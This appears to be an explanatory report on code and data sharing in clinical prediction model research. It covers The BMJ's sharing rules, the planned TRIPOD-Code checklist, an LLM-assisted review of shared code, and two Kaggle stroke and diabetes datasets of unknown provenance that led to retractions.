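Journals have more power than guideline groups because they can refuse to publish. *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ* (Loder, Macdonald and colleagues, 2024) announced two rules that took effect on 1 May 2024. Trial authors must put the relevant data in a lasting public repository before publication, and all researchers must submit their analytical code, which the journal publishes with the paper. The journal had required some trial authors to promise data on reasonable request since 2013, and all of them since 2015, but the editors acknowledged that not everyone had kept the promise. Elizabeth Loder, the journal's head of research, also co-authored TRIPOD+AI.

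Most prediction studies use existing records and are not trials, so the stricter data rule does not apply to them. The editors explained that permissions and privacy remain a problem for data held in registries. The BMJ's instructions for authors, *Article types and preparation*, require only a data sharing statement for these studies. The journal encourages their authors to offer data on reasonable request, which Collins considers inadequate. If authors ignore a request for a month, the journal may press them to share and can make the correspondence public, but it cannot force them to release anything.

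The code rule applies to prediction studies. Authors have to annotate their code and list the software versions, and the code should run without error on a suitable dataset. However, the journal does no formal code review, so code that fails could still be accepted. The rule also covers only the code that analyses the data and produces the results, as in item 18f, so a team could comply without submitting the fitted model. The journal asks that prediction studies follow TRIPOD, so item 22 applies too, but only to what they report.

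Loder and colleagues thought that a code requirement might have deterred the fraudulent Surgisphere papers published during the pandemic. This is speculative, since someone who invents data can still write working code to analyse them. Their more convincing argument is that code reveals analytical decisions that are hard to describe in a methods section.

There is some evidence that the stricter rule for trials works. *Availability of individual patient data*, a May 2026 preprint, compared trials the journal published in 2023 with those submitted under the new policy and published in 2025. Patient data were openly available for none of the 32 earlier trials and 19 of the 33 later ones (58%). In five other major journals with less stringent rules, the 2025 rates ranged from 0% to 5.6%, so a general trend towards openness probably does not explain the rise. But seven articles linked to a repository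 that yielded no data, which suggests that editors need to open the links. The comparison did not cover code or prediction studies.

### TRIPOD-Code

A team can meet item 18f with a link to a folder of unexplained scripts that nobody else can run. In February 2026, Pollard and colleagues, with Collins as senior author, published their plan for a further guideline, TRIPOD-Code. They found little guidance on what makes code clear and structured enough to share. Authors who post code often leave out how it is organised, what other software it needs, what the licence allows, whether anyone has tested it and how it will stay available. TRIPOD-Code will be a checklist of the minimum to report on these points.

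The plan has five stages:

1. The group reviews the code behind published prediction studies, especially those that used TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI.
2. It runs a Delphi survey of up to three rounds.
3. About 15 participants and the executive committee hold online consensus meetings.
4. The committee writes the checklist, taking account of comments from researchers, students, reviewers and editors who try out a draft.
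5. The group publishes and promotes the result.

The group plans to invite at least 200 people to the survey. If they take part at the same rates as people invited to the two TRIPOD+AI rounds (58% and 51%), 200 invitations would bring in between 100 and 120 panellists. Panellists will rate each item from 1 to 5, and an item will go forward if at least 70% of them give it a 4 or 5. It will then need 70% support at the consensus meeting, and items that fall just short will be discussed further.

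Pollard and colleagues treat model sharing as separate from code sharing, following the division between items 22 and 18f. They also separate the two because the trained weights of a complex model may need to be stored and managed separately from the scripts that produced them. TRIPOD-Code will offer some guidance on models and may refer authors to other standards, but it will mainly cover the code behind the published results. A paper could therefore share exemplary code without providing a usable model, so authors and editors will need to keep checking item 22.

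The first stage was under way when the protocol appeared, and the group does not seem to have published a finished checklist by early December 2026. In the meantime, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues recommend that authors use an open repository, preferably one that issues a permanent identifier, and discourage personal websites. Each project should have a "readme" file that lists the data and software it needs and explains how to run the code. Comments in the scripts should give the reason for each step, which the code alone does not show.

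## Tests of shared code and public datasets in 2026

The first stage of the TRIPOD-Code plan was a review of the code behind published prediction studies. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) reported the results in a preprint, *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, and later published a version in *Nature Medicine*. Collins, one of eleven authors, helped to plan the study and revise the paper, while others collected and analysed the data.

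They gathered every PubMed article that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI by 11 August 2025, which came to 6,658 after they removed duplicates. They excluded 1,407 whose full text they could not download from an open-access archive and 1,284 that did not develop, update or validate a prediction model, leaving 3,967. There were too many papers to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, to identify eligible papers and any links to code.

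To check the language model's screening, two researchers read 500 randomly chosen papers. They recorded 39 references to code, and the model found 36 of them. The model also found code in four papers where the researchers had recorded none. In three of those, the researchers had missed code in the supplementary material. The screening therefore seems reliable enough for a count of this size.

By this count, 482 papers (12.2%) shared code. The total may be slightly too high because the team did not check the code for 75 papers whose authors said it was in an appendix or for 27 that used a hosting site the team's software could not read. The team retrieved code for the other 380 papers, or 9.6% of the sample. Another 38 links failed, usually because the repository was private, the address contained an error or the link led to a user's profile page. Two repositories held no code.

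Code sharing rose from two of 44 papers (4.5%) in 2016 to 74 of 468 (15.8%) in 2025. Of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the sample, 17 had no papers with shared code, while *Nature Communications* had ten out of 14.

The 12.2% is lower than the 26% in Collins's 2024 cancer review (12 of 46 papers), but the two figures measure different things. The cancer review counted statements about code, including two that only offered it on request, whereas Sounack and colleagues looked for a link or an appendix. Counting failed links and empty repositories would have raised their total to 522 papers, or 13.2%, still excluding offers on request. The 46 cancer papers also all used machine learning and came from a single month, while the 3,967 cover a decade, all of medicine and many ordinary regression models. Within the larger sample, where the counting method stayed the same, code sharing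 trended upwards.

Authors who cite a reporting guideline probably pay more attention to openness than those who don't, so Sounack and colleagues think the rate across all prediction research may be lower than 12.2%.

### What the repositories contain

The team then used the language model to assess the 380 repositories for 14 features that make code easier to understand and rerun. The table lists nine of these features, with repository counts calculated from the published percentages.

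| Feature | Share of the 380 | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| README file | 80.5% | 306 |
| README that explains the purpose and expected outputs | 52.1% | 198 |
| Code organised into reusable parts | 42.4% | 161 |
| List of required software | 37.6% | 143 |
| Original or sample data | 37.1% | 141 |
| Licence | 35.3% | 134 |
| Software versions | 21.6% | 82 |
| Hardware requirements | 8.4% | 32 |
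| Tests that the code works as intended | 3.9% | 15 |

About 2% of the 3,967 papers had a repository that listed software versions (82 repositories). The share that gave exact versions may be lower, since the team also accepted a minimum version, which lets a user install any later release. The same script can give different results under different releases. In 2019, the developers of R changed how its standard function draws random samples, so a script that splits patients into two groups at random may now split them differently, even with the same seed. Among the 286 repositories whose code used randomness, the code set a seed in 64.3%.

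The language model was less dependable at assessing repositories than at screening papers. The two researchers assessed 29 repositories by hand, and their results fully matched the model's on README files, licences and tests. However, about four in ten of the repositories that the model recorded as having a software list did not have one, in the researchers' judgement. If that error rate held across all the repositories, the true share with a list would be nearer 23% than 37.6%, although 29 repositories are too few for a firm correction. The researchers also found some features, such as adequate documentation, hard to judge consistently.

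Sounack and colleagues assessed shared code without running it. Their preprint describes software that turned each repository into text and a language model that read the text. Bwiza Gihana (2026), in *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code*, an MIT News article about the *Nature Medicine* version, describes the same kind of assessment, covering documentation, software requirements and terms of reuse. Yet the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, which led the study with MIT, described shared code as "rarely reproducible" in a press release published by OncLive, *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026). The study cannot support that claim, because a repository with no README may run at the first attempt, and one with all 14 features may produce a different AUC from the one in the paper.

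Missing software lists make failure more likely, and attempts to run shared code in other fields have had poor results. Sounack and colleagues cite an attempt to rerun thousands of Python notebooks (documents that mix code with its output) from biomedical papers. Only 5.3% of the notebooks ran from start to finish. Prediction code may do better or worse. To find out, someone would have to obtain the data where possible for a sample of the 380 repositories, run the code, and compare the output with the published results.

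The review also did not measure whether papers shared their models. The team told the language model to ignore repositories that held only models or data. In one of the 500 hand-checked papers, the authors had put their fitted models on GitHub. The two researchers did not count this as code because it was not strictly the analysis.

### Did TRIPOD+AI increase code sharing?

In 2025, authors shared code in 30 of the 101 papers that cited only TRIPOD+AI (29.7%) and in 42 of the 356 that cited only the older TRIPOD (11.8%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval about 8 to 27 percentage points). The new guideline might explain it, since TRIPOD+AI added an item on code.

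But research teams chose which guideline to use. Those that adopted the new one within about a year of its publication probably follow debates about reporting closely, and many might have shared their code without it. Its name may also appeal most to machine learning teams, who more routinely post code on GitHub.

Differences between journals alone could explain the gap in code sharing between TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD papers. *npj Digital Medicine*, for example, reserves the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable, and 57.1% of its 28 papers shared code. Suppose that authors share code in 50% of papers in strict journals and 10% of papers elsewhere, whichever guideline they cite. If half of the TRIPOD+AI papers and 5% of the TRIPOD papers appeared in strict journals, the sharing rates would be 30% and 12%. These hypothetical rates are close to the real ones, even though the example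 assumes that the guideline has no effect.

The overall rate hardly changed between 2024 (14.5%) and 2025 (15.8%). This could mean that authors who switched to the new checklist were already sharing code. But fewer than a quarter of the 2025 papers cited the checklist, so even a real effect would have changed the overall rate only slightly. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that study type and journal may explain part of the difference. Comparing similar studies within the same journals would be more informative.

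### Two public datasets of unknown origin

Code can be well organised, fully documented and easy to run even if the data it analyses don't describe real patients. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in two datasets that anyone can download. Their article, *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, appeared in *BMC Medicine* in June, with Collins as the third of four authors.

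Both datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, are on Kaggle, a website where people upload data and compete to build models. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology, found them while looking for data for his thesis but could not trace their source. He and his co-authors checked them against nine TRIPOD+AI items about the source of a study's data. Neither dataset met any of the nine, according to QUT (2026), the university's statement on the study. Kaggle had no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

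The datasets also contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's May 2026 news report *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Hospital records usually have many gaps because staff do not measure everything in every patient.

Neither oddity proves that somebody invented the data. Two real patients can have identical rows if a dataset records only a few rounded facts about each, and whoever uploaded the file may have removed incomplete records first. A record of how the data were handled would settle the question, but there isn't one. Gibson and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not verify either dataset's authenticity, and that nobody should use the datasets to inform research or practice.

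Duplicates can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a record appears twice, and a team trains a model on a random 80% of the rows and tests it on the rest. If one copy lands in the test data, there is about an 80% chance that the other is in the training data. A flexible model may then have partly memorized its outcome, and the team will report an AUC that is too high.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published prediction model studies that used one of the datasets. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, the studies came from 32 countries, and 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles included practical recommendations. The models also appeared in 86 review articles. Adrian Barnett, Gibson's supervisor and a co-author, told Retraction Watch that this has a "laundering effect", because readers of a review seldom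 go back to the original data.

Three models had evidence of use in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another. The evidence seems to consist of the developers' own statements. According to Retraction Watch, one team wrote in its article that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another claimed that its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third said it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. Developers had built 11 further models into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online in July. Nobody has reported how many patients, if any, received different treatment because of these models.

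Some authors gave a source for the stroke data, but they disagreed about it. Two articles referred to clinics in Bangladesh, while others named the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or electronic records from the consultancy McKinsey. These accounts can hardly all be true. Barnett said most of these authors were "clearly lying". Some may instead have copied a claim from an earlier paper without checking it.

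### Retractions and Kaggle's response

By mid-May, *Scientific Reports* had retracted three papers because their authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy. An author of one of them had defended the stroke dataset by listing 25 other articles that used it. The publishers Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI said in May that they were investigating other papers. By 10 July, seven of the 125 papers had been retracted, according to QUT. Gibson and Barnett want journals to attach expressions of concern, which are formal warnings to readers, to all the papers.

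The warnings have not stopped people from using the data. In early July, a new preprint on stroke prediction justified its choice of dataset by calling it widely adopted and saying that more than 100 articles had used it. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), the figure came from Barnett and his colleagues, who had counted the articles to show how far the problem had spread.

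Kaggle told Retraction Watch in May that the two datasets did not break its terms of service and that it relies on users to describe where their data come from. It said that synthetic data are legitimate on the site but are meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical decisions. This fairly describes the site's purpose, and a student who practises on made-up records does no harm. But a researcher can follow that advice only if the dataset's page makes clear that the records are synthetic or of unknown origin. Neither Retraction Watch report includes a reply from the people who uploaded the two datasets.

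Kaggle did remove a different dataset, a collection of photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. Many of them had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke, and some were film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. On 29 June, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on a stroke detection model trained on these images. Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle did not act. He then traced four of the photographs to a Canadian dental journal, which complained about copyright, and Kaggle took the collection down. The tabular stroke dataset was still available at the end of July.

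Gibson and colleagues chose their two datasets because they were popular and lacked a clear source, so the study cannot show how common such data are among the more than 550,000 datasets on Kaggle. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 of them.

### Why provenance matters

A team could use the stroke dataset and follow almost all the advice on open science by linking to the data, posting tidy code with a fixed seed and exact software versions, and publishing the fitted model. Anyone could then rerun the study and get exactly the same AUC. If the records are invented, the AUC measures only how well the model predicts invented strokes. Testing the model on a held-back part of the same file would not expose the problem, because those rows are just as doubtful. An external evaluation on real patients could expose it, if someone did one before a clinic used the model.

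Free access probably helped the datasets spread, because collecting patient data takes years and a researcher who needs a publication can download these files in seconds. It also exposed the problem, since Gibson and colleagues could count the duplicates themselves. If one team had kept the same doubtful records on a private server, outsiders would have had to rely on that team's account of them. Restricted data can also have good provenance, since a cancer registry that releases records only to approved applicants can still explain publicly how it collects and checks them.

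In their 2025 review of machine learning in cancer, Collins and his co-authors had made the general argument for data provenance, the documented record of where, when, why and how a dataset was collected and handled. They described it as a safeguard against fraud, because others can check a detailed history, which makes invented data harder to pass off as real. Without it, they argued, researchers cannot tell genuine findings from manufactured ones, and a flawed model could endanger patients. They regard a transparent, auditable history as an ethical requirement.

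Provenance matters even when the data are real. The same review advises that data should represent the patients for whom the model is intended, and that using American records to build a model for use in China, for example, would need careful justification. Nobody can judge whether a dataset meets that standard without knowing which country it came from.

When the data were recorded matters just as much. The stroke dataset includes smoking status and body mass index, but the values alone don't show whether they were recorded before or after the strokes. Values recorded before a stroke might help to predict it. If they were recorded afterwards, some patients may have given up smoking or lost weight because of the stroke, and the model would be using the effects of a stroke to predict it.

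Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and data repositories require provenance reporting. This would stop authors from leaving the source blank, but the conflicting accounts of the stroke data suggest that some would give a guess or a falsehood instead. A statement of provenance needs details that an editor can check, such as the name of the hospital or registry, the dates of collection, the ethics approval number and a contact who can confirm the source.
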